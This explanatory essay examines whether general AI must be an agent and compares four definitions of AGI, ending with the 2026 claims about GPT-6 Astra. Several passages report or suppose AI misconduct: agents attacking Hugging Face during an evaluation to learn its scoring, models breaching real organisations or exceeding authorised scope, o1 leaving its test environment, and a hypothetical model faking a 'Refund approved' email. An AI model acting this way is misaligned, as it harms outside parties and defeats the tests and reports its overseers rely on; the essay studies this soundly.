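Gwern has a stronger case for doubting that Google Maps is a harmless adviser, because so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic. That alone doesn't give it a goal. But a participant in Grace's reading group imagined a later version that sends drivers along different routes to prevent congestion and learns from where they go. That version would be an agent by the causal test, because it would choose routes for their effect on traffic, though each driver would still see an ordinary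 map.

### General ability as a set of services

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes a future where very capable AI need not be one general agent. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains the idea with Google Translate and AlphaGo. They were separate programs, and nobody had any reason to write one that did both tasks. Superintelligent AI could similarly be a collection of services that each turn certain inputs into certain outputs.

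In Drexler's picture, a collection of AI services is general as a whole, and its users supply the goals. A town works somewhat like this. Its plumber, dentist, baker and other workers can together do thousands of jobs, more than any one resident could, and the town doesn't need an overall aim.

The example is out of date, because developers have since built single models that translate, write code and summarise contracts. But a company can still sell a general model as many limited services. A tool that only translates text is a limited service, even if the model behind it could also plan an event.

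The services approach is harder to maintain when someone has to coordinate the services. Suppose a couple hires a hall, a caterer and a printer, and the hall floods. Somebody must find another hall and stop the printer before the invitations go out with the wrong address. A service that handled such problems for months would be an agent with respect to the wedding. Drexler did not deny that people might build such services. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated".

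### From answering questions to acting

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, thinks people will turn general models into agents because doing so is useful and easy. In *AGI isn't just a technology*, he accepts Gwern's reasons and adds that agents can set themselves subgoals, which makes hard problems much easier to solve. In *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”*, he predicts that if developers first create an AGI without agency, they will quickly make it agentic, because agency may be easy to "bolt on".

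Suppose someone wants a refund for a cancelled train and has a model that only answers questions. Developers could turn it into an agent in five steps:

1. Ask for the next action. A scaffold gives the model the user's request and asks what to do first. The model suggests opening the rail company's claims page. The goal is the user's, and the model has only answered a question.
2. Carry it out. The scaffold opens the page, so the model's answer has an effect without anyone approving it. The goal is still the user's, although the scaffold now holds a written copy.
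3. Feed back the result. The page asks for a booking number, and the scaffold adds this to its record of what has happened. The goal has not moved.
4. Repeat. The scaffold sends the record back with the original request, and the model suggests searching the user's email for the number. If the claims page stops working, it may suggest telephoning. The model, scaffold and record now pursue the refund together, but the scaffold stores the goal. If someone replaced the request with one to book a hotel, the same model would start looking for hotels.
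5. Train on success at whole tasks. Developers run the system on many tasks, score each attempt by its result, and adjust the model so that successful sequences of actions become more likely. Some of the goal-directedness is now in the model itself, because it has learned to try other routes when one fails, and it may do so in any scaffold.

The first four steps leave the model unchanged. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains that even a model trained only on human text can take part in such a loop. When the input describes someone's goals, the model produces what a person with those goals would probably write.

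After the fifth step, it is harder to say whose goal the system pursues. The model may have learned to do what users ask, or to do whatever the scoring program counts as success. Suppose the scoring program looks for an email with the heading "Refund approved". A model that has learned to satisfy the program might write that email itself, which wouldn't get the user any money. Researchers could distinguish the two by changing what the program looks for while keeping the user's request the same, much as Kenton and colleagues moved the mouse's cheese.

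*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its developers want this. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which went outside its test environment to fix a broken test. This behaviour fits the argument, but a single case can't show how much of it came from training and how much from the instructions.

In the comments on *AGI isn't just a technology*, one reader was surprised by how little agency language models had for their apparent intelligence, and said that nobody in AI alignment had predicted this gap. Another replied that the models had an enormous amount of agency, because they wrote plans without being told to, and because someone had connected one to a command line within weeks in 2020 to try to make it autonomous. Writing a plan shows that a model can suggest actions, and connecting it to a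 computer shows that it is easy to build a loop in which the model acts, but neither shows that the loop works. Herd acknowledged in the same discussion that AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in such a loop, had failed on its first public try, but he expected more serious attempts to do better.

Herd also argues that agency follows from real understanding. Someone who has just heard of the platypus might imagine hunting one, realise they don't know how big it is, and ask. They are pursuing the goal of understanding the animal better. He suspects that an AGI with only some of these abilities would be harder to build than one with all of them. But he grants that language models use concepts remarkably well without such a process, and the goal in his example is a small one. A librarian can achieve it by looking up the size of a platypus, and may then go back to waiting for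 the next visitor.

### A deliberately non-agentic design

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues agree that companies are turning general models into agents, and they want an alternative. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they propose Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world without trying to change it. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can act) and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have very limited affordances and no goals. It is therefore a deliberate attempt to build the disputed combination of high generality and low agency.

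The system has two parts. A world model generates theories of what caused the data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. For example, suppose a lawn is wet, and the system gives a 70% probability to rain and 30% to a sprinkler. If the street would be wet 95% of the time after rain and 10% of the time after sprinkling, the probability that the street is wet is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 70%. The system would also treat "someone wrote that it rained" and "it rained" as separate claims, because people can be wrong or lie.

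Several features should prevent the system from developing goals. It would train on a fixed set of data and never receive rewards for what its answers caused. It would keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer. Each well-posed question would have a single correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects.

Forecasts can break this last rule. If a trusted system predicted that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and make the prediction true. A prediction that the bank would survive might also come true, so the system would in effect choose what happened. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This removes the choice but makes some forecasts less useful. A traffic forecast that assumes no driver sees it may be wrong as soon as drivers start following it.

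Scientist AI could also suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people would decide whether to run them. This would provide some of the benefit that Gwern attributes to agents, the ability to choose what to learn from, though people would still slow the process down. Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if the risk was too high.

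Bengio and colleagues raise the most serious criticism themselves. A user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. Those are the first four steps of the refund example, and they would turn the system into an agent. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but add that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties. Their design therefore gives a reason to think that a general system need not be an agent, but it cannot ensure that users won't turn it into one.

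A better predictor could even make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models used as tools build up a store of planning ability that future agents can use. The paper discusses restricting agents and promoting tools, but says people will likely build agents anyway. It therefore raises the possibility of speeding up work on agents, so that they arrive before the available planning ability grows too large. Speeding up would be a mistake if regulation could delay agents for long.

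As of 2025, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields, not on anything as broad as a language model. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt an existing model as a guardrail, but that model might already have acquired goals in its earlier training. They expect that a version trained from scratch would be unlikely to have hidden goals, because the system assigns higher probability to simpler theories. Ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory about a thousand times less probable, but they say this argument needs more research.

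### Longer tasks

GPT-4 was already broad when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it soon failed when a task required many steps. METR measures this ability by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours, around 200 times GPT-4's figure, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A correction METR made in March 2026 lowered some recent figures by up to 20%, which is small compared with a 200-fold increase.

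Breadth grew much less over part of the same period. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the total score on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measured roughly doubled, while the time horizon became about sixty times as long. The two scales are too different to compare closely, but a model can evidently attempt a very wide range of tasks well before it can finish long ones.

A model's horizon can lengthen just because it makes fewer mistakes, without any change in its goals or in how inclined it is to pursue long tasks. Suppose a task has many steps and any mistake is fatal. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693, so its horizon is ten times as long.

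METR also chooses the tasks, so the horizon doesn't measure whether a model would start one unprompted. The result depends partly on the scaffold, which can greatly change a model's benchmark score.

The longer horizons show that general models can now act as agents when someone asks them to. Few 12-hour tasks go exactly to plan, so a system that completes them must usually notice when something has failed and try something else. By the causal test, such a system is very likely an agent with respect to the task for as long as the task lasts.

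Testing whether generality and agency vary independently would require measuring both in a large sample of real systems, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated only four. But developers now routinely give general models tools and train them on whole tasks, so one can reasonably guess that a new general model will often run as an agent. In that sense the two properties no longer vary independently. But the connection comes largely from what people do with the models. The same model can work for hours on a programming project for one customer and just translate text for another.

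### Actions that nobody requested

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

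The attack is much stronger evidence of agency than a long time horizon, because nobody had asked for it and it makes most sense as a way to do better in the evaluation. It is also what one would expect if training on success had taught the models to satisfy whatever check decides the score. But the agents were working on a task someone had given them, so the attack doesn't show that they had a goal they would have carried into other tasks.

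Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). If the models mistook real targets for test ones, they were still pursuing the goal they had been given. That would be agency, but it would not require the models to have any goal of their own.

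The UK's AI Security Institute has tested in simulations how often models attack targets outside their task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only completed attacks, so Astra may have tried more often or may just have succeeded more often when it tried. Comparing attempts would give better evidence about agency.

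OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). A developer could offer a model like this only as a question-answering service, with no tools and no loop. That would greatly reduce its autonomy, but the model would keep what it had learned from training on whole tasks and could use it again if someone put it back in a scaffold.

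## Four things people mean by AGI

The 2023 forum answer listed four things people mean by "AGI": AI that can do a wide range of tasks, AI that can learn new tasks, AI that is consistently superhuman, and superintelligence. People rarely say which one they mean, and a machine can easily meet one definition but not another.

### A wide range of tasks

The least demanding definition counts a system as an AGI if it can do most kinds of intellectual task at a stated level, including tasks that its developers never planned for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), claimed that the language models of the time had already crossed this line. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who works at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, listed five kinds of breadth:

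- Topics. The models train on text about almost anything that people have written about online.
- Tasks. One model can answer questions, summarise, translate, explain and write stories.
- Modalities. Some models handle images and sound as well as text, and could in principle handle any signal from a sensor.
- Languages. Large models can converse in dozens of languages, and can translate between some pairs for which they have seen no example translations.
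- Instructability. A user can describe or demonstrate a new task in the prompt. One of their examples asks for "equiantonyms", which the prompt defines as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take".

Some people separate general AI from narrow AI by instructability. They call a model general if it attempts whatever task a user describes, including tasks its engineers never thought of. They still regard a program trained on fifty tasks as narrow, because its engineers thought of all fifty.

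They compare these models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Today's computers are far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general because it could follow instructions that included loops and conditions. The comparison makes it plausible that a system can be general before it performs well. However, ENIAC's engineers could tell from its design which calculations it could carry out, whereas people mostly find out which tasks a language model does well by trying them.

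In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's view that a model can master language by learning to predict the next word and then go on to do much else, because good prediction takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Musser adds that people are different, since someone who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still play chess and compose music. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher makes a related objection in Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, arguing that nobody should expect a language program to be able to think.

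The best-known objection to the 2023 claim is that language models are too unreliable to count as AGI. Marcus (2023) and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that the models could not reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, although their training text presumably explained how to do all three. Marcus had earlier included reliability in criteria for AGI that he drew up after consulting Goertzel and Legg, so he and Davis accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of changing the standard.

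Marcus and Davis also point out that graphics chips, which engineers developed for video games, turned out to be useful for training neural networks, yet nobody calls the chips AGI. This comparison is less convincing because a programmer has to write new software for each new use of a chip, while a language model accepts a new request in plain English.

Much of the disagreement is about how well a system must perform. Suppose a tax adviser will answer questions on any part of the tax code but gets one in ten wrong. A client who can't tell which answers are wrong can't safely act on any of them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would emphasise the adviser's breadth, while Marcus and Davis would emphasise her mistakes.

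Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that the models have many flaws, but say that fixing every flaw, including those that people have, would mean building a superintelligence. This overlooks the intermediate standard of being about as reliable as a competent person, which an ordinary accountant meets without being superhuman. The specific failures that Marcus and Davis listed are now a poor guide to what models can do, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics in 2025. But a newer model could still be both broad and unreliable.

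Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a later version of the claim in *Nature*. They conclude that generally intelligent machines exist "by reasonable standards", so their answer also depends on the standard used.

Testing the claim requires choosing a list of tasks, a level of performance and the share of tasks a system must pass. Ordinary exams are a poor choice because, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out, a person who passes a law exam can usually handle related questions too, but a model may have trained on exactly the kinds of questions in the exam.

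Gato, a DeepMind model from 2022, is hard to classify. The same network could play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. AISafety.info, an introductory site about risks from AI, reports that some people call such systems AGI because one model can do so many tasks. But Gato was trained mostly on examples of the tasks it performed. Its range is wide if we count every task it could do, but narrow if we count only tasks that nobody planned for.

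### The ability to learn new tasks

Other people use "AGI" to mean a system that can learn skills it did not start with. In his 2015 book on the technological singularity, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan defines it roughly as AI that is not specialised for particular tasks but can learn to do as many kinds of task as a person can. IBM, summarising the definitions that Morris and colleagues collected, lists the ability to learn new tasks separately from human-level performance. A newborn baby illustrates the difference, because she can do almost nothing yet but could learn to be a surgeon.

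Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes learning the whole of intelligence. If someone plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. A chess program's strength doesn't support the same inference, because its developers may have supplied the skill themselves or bought it with an enormous amount of practice. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For each task, the formula is roughly:

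skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Skill is how well the system does the task once it has finished learning. In the simplest version, this is the level at which it counts as having solved the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much of a good solution the system still has to work out, beyond what its developers built in and what was enough to succeed in practice. It runs from 0 to 1. If the test repeats the practice questions, the difficulty is 0.
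- Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before it began to practise.
- Experience is the amount of new and relevant information it received during practice. If a fast learner needs ten examples and a slow one needs a hundred, the formula charges each for the number it needed.

Chollet then averages the result over many tasks and gives more weight to the valuable ones. A learner that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

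Suppose that three systems all reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, and that this standard counts as a skill of 1. The numbers are invented:

| System | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Program with the game built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three would win equally often, so a test of performance alone could not tell them apart.

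Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Chollet designed a practical test instead, a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has three tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The original set had 1,000 different puzzles, and Chollet kept 200 secret so that developers couldn't build in the answers. The puzzles assume only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as that objects persist and can be counted. Chollet reported that a typical person could solve most of the puzzles without practice.

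A high score is good evidence that a system can learn an abstract rule from a few examples, but much weaker evidence that it could learn Portuguese or plumbing, which Shanahan's definition would also require.

The hardest question for this definition is whether learning within a single conversation counts. Suppose a user explains a card game they invented to a language model in two paragraphs, with five sample hands, and the model then plays correctly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would count this, and they call this kind of learning "an especially meaningful meta-task for general AI". But the same Scientific American article objects that a model's knowledge is fixed once its training ends. It cites a test of Goertzel's in which a robot has to go through college as a student would.

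Chollet's framework allows either answer. One could treat the training process as the learner and the model as its finished product. What the model picks up about the card game would then be working memory, like a chess player's memory of the moves so far. Or one could treat the model as the learner. Its relevant prior knowledge would then count as priors, and the rules and sample hands as experience. It would earn much credit if the game was new, but little if the game was whist with the suits renamed.

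Treating the model as the learner makes more sense here, because the user wants to know what this model can learn, not how it came to exist. The model can learn something quickly within a session, but it doesn't remember it in the next one. If a scaffold keeps notes for the model, the learner is the model and its notes together.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, show how much this memory matters. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026), one model scored 62.7% when the test removed its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning.

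The user may also be doing some of the learning. Kriuk (2026) argues in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that people adjust the system by hand when they choose how to word a prompt, so engineers have "moved, not removed" the human. If the user had to explain the card game four different ways before the model understood it, the user deserves some of the credit. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much models have to read in order to learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, and would still learn and reason much better.

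Learning in a conversation is therefore real learning, but it is limited to what a system can pick up from the conversation and its notes. Shanahan's definition requires a system to be able to learn as wide a range of things as people can, including trades that take years. To show that a system met this definition, testers would have to give it long courses of practice in subjects new to both the system and its developers, and compare its progress with that of human beginners.

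### Better than people at everything

Consistently superhuman AI does better than people at every task on some list. This is much stricter than requiring a high average score. A system that beats the best human specialist at 999 tasks but can't do the thousandth is not consistently superhuman. If the list has no end, no number of successes can fully prove that a system is consistently superhuman.

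"Better than people" could mean better than the average adult, a qualified professional, the best specialist alive or a whole team. A system that ranked at the 60th percentile of skilled adults in every occupation would be worse than two in five plumbers at plumbing and two in five patent lawyers at patent law. Yet nobody alive could match its range of skills, because no one is competent at both of these and also at dentistry, violin-making and air traffic control.

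Morris and colleagues use the strictest comparison for the top level of their grid, where a system has to outperform everyone on most tasks, but not necessarily all. They call a general system at that level superintelligent, so their grid has no separate place for a system that is only slightly better than everyone. Scientific American points out that they do not explain how to establish the human skill levels a system has to beat.

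The choice of tasks is just as important. In a test often attributed to Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Most people can do this, but tasks like it have long been difficult for robots. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that as machines kept having trouble handling objects, common definitions of AGI narrowed to mental tasks, and later to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If a definition depends on a machine's weakest task, removing that task makes the definition much easier to meet.

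AISafety.info expects future AI, like current AI, to have a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people. By the time a system reaches human level at its worst task, it will probably be far beyond human level at others. A system need only be slightly better than people at every task to count as consistently superhuman, but the first one to do so would probably be enormously better at most tasks.

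### Superintelligence

Bostrom defines a superintelligence, as quoted by AISafety.info, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Greatly" makes this stricter than being consistently superhuman, so a system that was 1% better than the best person at every task would be consistently superhuman but not superintelligent. "Virtually all" makes it looser, so a system that was a thousand times better at everything except telling jokes would still be superintelligent, even though it wouldn't be consistently superhuman.

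The definition sets no threshold for "greatly", so it covers an enormous range. It includes, at the lower end, a system that can do in a month what the best specialist in any field would need a year to do. It also includes a system that could out-think every university, company and government combined, and even the Jupiter-sized computers some people have imagined. Whether a superintelligence could design a new vaccine in an afternoon therefore depends on which of these is meant.

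The definition is also unclear about whether "humans" means individuals or organisations. A large company can design an airliner but no engineer could do it alone, so a system far better than any engineer might still be worse than the company at this task.

Speed is a difficult case. Suppose a system thinks exactly like a good engineer, only a thousand times faster. It does nearly three years of thinking in a day, so it would far outperform any engineer with the same deadline. But if a problem needs an idea that this engineer would never have had, the extra speed won't help.

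To show that a system is superintelligent, testers could give it problems that experts in many fields have failed to solve despite decades of work, and see whether it solves most of them. Even spectacular results in one field would not be enough, since a narrow system could produce them.

Early AGI researchers saw superintelligence as a later stage that AGI would lead to because, as Goertzel told Musser, "the human level is an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas now finds that many people who say "AGI" mean either superintelligence or something else, such as machine consciousness. The language of AI companies may add to the confusion. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone, and also writes of putting "truly general AI" in people's hands and of a few companies controlling "superintelligence". He doesn't define these terms or say how they differ.

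### Which definitions imply which

A superintelligence must have a wide range, because it outperforms people in virtually all domains. A consistently superhuman system must too, as long as the list of tasks is long and varied. But a system can have a wide range without outperforming anyone at any task.

A system can have a wide range of skills without being able to learn, like Gato, or be able to learn without yet having a wide range, like the newborn baby. If the list includes learning, a consistently superhuman system has to learn better than people. If the list contains only finished skills, a system could in principle have had all of them built in.

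An extreme case is a hypothetical answer machine that answers questions in every field far better than any expert, but does nothing between questions and remembers nothing from one to the next. The table compares it with more familiar examples. The last column adds agency, which none of the four definitions includes.

| | Wide range | Learns new tasks | Consistently superhuman | Superintelligent | Agency |
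|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | Only at arithmetic | No | No |
| Chess engine | No | No | Only at chess | No | On the board |
| Chat model without tools | Yes, for tasks in words | Within a conversation | No | No | Usually little |
| Ten-year-old child | Yes, at a child's level | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Answer machine | Yes, for questions | Within a question | Yes, if every task is a question | Yes, if questions cover nearly every domain | No |

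A chat model would beat a child in most school exams, but over a winter the child can learn to swim, play the drums and get on with a new stepbrother. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because mental abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, are flexible and learn fast, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. If she is right, a machine that excelled at learning might be worse at other tasks as a result.

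A machine with exactly the abilities of a ten-year-old would be an AGI by Shanahan's definition, but not by that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who require the abilities of a well-educated adult.

### Definitions that mention goals

In the table, agency varies separately from the other columns. The child has agency but isn't superhuman at anything, and the answer machine could be superintelligent without having agency. Nobody has built the answer machine, so the example shows that the four definitions don't require goals, but not that a real system of that kind would lack them.

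Chollet's definition comes closest to mentioning goals. His measure compares what different learners achieve. He assumes that each learner's "goal" is to become skilled at the task, but says that he does not try to model why it should pursue this goal.

Other definitions explicitly include goals. The 2007 book required an AGI to control itself autonomously. Kriuk describes general systems as ones that form their own goals. The researcher Joe Carlsmith avoids the word AGI and writes about "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. AISafety.info explains that such a system outperforms people at important tasks, pursues goals using its model of the world, and understands its position relative to people. Carlsmith names each property separately, so a reader can ask which ones a particular machine has.

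OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which combines autonomy, performance, breadth and economic value. The definition has practical consequences because OpenAI also promises in the charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

Whether an AI system is "highly autonomous" depends partly on what it is allowed to do. Suppose a bank's system does all the work of assessing loans, but the law requires a person to sign each one. If the government repealed that law, the system would become more autonomous, and might become an AGI, without any change to its software. The charter also doesn't say how much autonomy counts as high. Business Standard takes "highly autonomous" to mean that the system can work without a person directing every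 action, which many factory robots already do.

The charter uses the plural "systems" and doesn't say that one system has to do all the work. A thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, could together outperform people at most work. They would be something like the collection of services Drexler described. If such a collection counts, the charter doesn't require any single system to be general.

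"Outperform humans" again doesn't specify which humans. It also leaves out cost. A translation program that is almost free could take over most translation work even if it is slightly worse than a professional.

"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or money. In a town with 60 cleaners who each earn £20,000 a year and 40 engineers who each earn £60,000, the engineers would hold 40% of the jobs but earn two-thirds of the wages. A system that outperformed every engineer but couldn't clean would therefore do most of the town's economically valuable work if measured by wages, but less than half if measured by jobs.

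"Economically valuable work" leaves out much of what people use their minds for, such as raising their own children or comforting a friend. It does include physical work, so a system that worked only at a computer might not qualify. The standard also changes over time, because people take up other work when a machine makes a task very cheap. A system that could have done most of the paid work of 2018 might fall short of the standard twenty years later, partly because it had made that work so cheap.

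The charter's definition comes closest to the idea of consistently superhuman AI, but it replaces "every task" with "most" and adds autonomy. It doesn't mention learning. The answer machine wouldn't meet this definition, because it waits for each question and can't carry out a job. But it would probably meet another OpenAI definition, from *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention autonomy or economic value.

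The charter doesn't mention goals either, and a system can be autonomous without having any, as a garden sprinkler is. But even without the words "highly autonomous", the charter's definition would still require agency as well as breadth and skill. Like Suleyman's money-making test, much paid work, such as managing a building site, can be done well only by a system that acts as an agent while the job lasts.

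## Why people disagree about whether and when AGI arrives

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may disagree about what today's machines can do, or only about which machines should be called AGI. In 2026 two well-known executives said it had arrived, and much of the argument that followed mixed up these two kinds of disagreement. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have the same problem.

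### The claims of 2026

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March that he thought AGI had been achieved. Fridman had asked whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion within 5 to 20 years. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, Huang answered that it was possible now, then pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. He put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Gulf News' *'I think we've achieved AGI'* adds that he meant groups of agents might, with people guiding them, create a product that became popular for a while, not that AI was already running companies independently.

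This is an odd test of generality, because a system could pass it with one app that succeeded by luck and still be very bad at everything else, and because nearly every human would fail it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived, and Brockman reshared the post. Brockman added that people might date the new era from this model, the previous one or the next one (Business Today, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang's post didn't mention the billion-dollar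 company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

Brockman had been more specific in the spring. According to R&D World (2026), he told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" and described an AI that would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. That is the first of the four definitions, a wide range of tasks, with a minimum level of performance. His September claim could be tested if he meant the same thing, but he didn't say that he did.

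Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence or definitions, and called the post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, because Nvidia sells AI chips, and Brockman has one too. This is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Marcus's own test was a list of ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Under the terms they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Marcus thought Astra could do only one or two.

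The list combines criteria for AGI with criteria for matching leading humans. Most adults could do one of its tasks, laughing at the right moments in a film, but very few could do another, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make "well-educated adult" concrete, but it sets a much higher standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, even though Marcus had earlier helped to develop the definition based on a well-educated adult. The complaint is fair, because a system could fail Marcus's test and still match an ordinary graduate at everything. His low count is some evidence that Astra can't match the best people in many fields.

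Marcus and the two executives disagreed less about Astra than this exchange suggests. In his first reaction, which the forum user gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called it "pretty impressive" and said that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance.

### A wide range, but at what level?

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. The society, which organizes the yearly AGI conference, notes that neither executive specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The proposed tests include Turing's imitation game and others involving robot students, video games and self-driving cars. For some of the tests, including the imitation game, the only evidence comes from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities.

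The society also warns against giving one system credit for another's work. Within days of the executives' claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An unreleased, more capable model produced the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and check it. The proof is relevant to what OpenAI can build, but not to whether Astra is an AGI.

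Astra can do many kinds of tasks. Fried describes a demonstration in which it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also looking for food and booking a tennis court. Anyone who agrees with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that the language models of 2023 were already AGI would count Astra as AGI too, but would see better performance as the only new thing in the announcement.

Stricter definitions require a certain level of performance in every area. Kahn describes a framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, which divides general intelligence into ten mental faculties. It compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, and a model would have to match the median adult on all ten faculties to be an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult instead, and gave GPT-5 a score of 57%. Both approaches are meant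 to find a model's weakest areas, which a few impressive demonstrations won't reveal.

OpenAI's own results for Astra include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer. These scores don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer, because the two tests aren't equally hard. They also don't show what an ordinary adult would score. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. If he is right, Astra hasn't matched every human mental ability, but it could still be able to do most kinds of intellectual task.

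### Learning to play without instructions

The best evidence that Astra can learn new tasks comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Like Chollet's original puzzles, the games assume only basic knowledge. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize first tested about 500 members of the public. For each level, it used the median number of actions among the people who completed it as the human baseline. The score depends on both whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs, so a system can't do well by trying every possibility.

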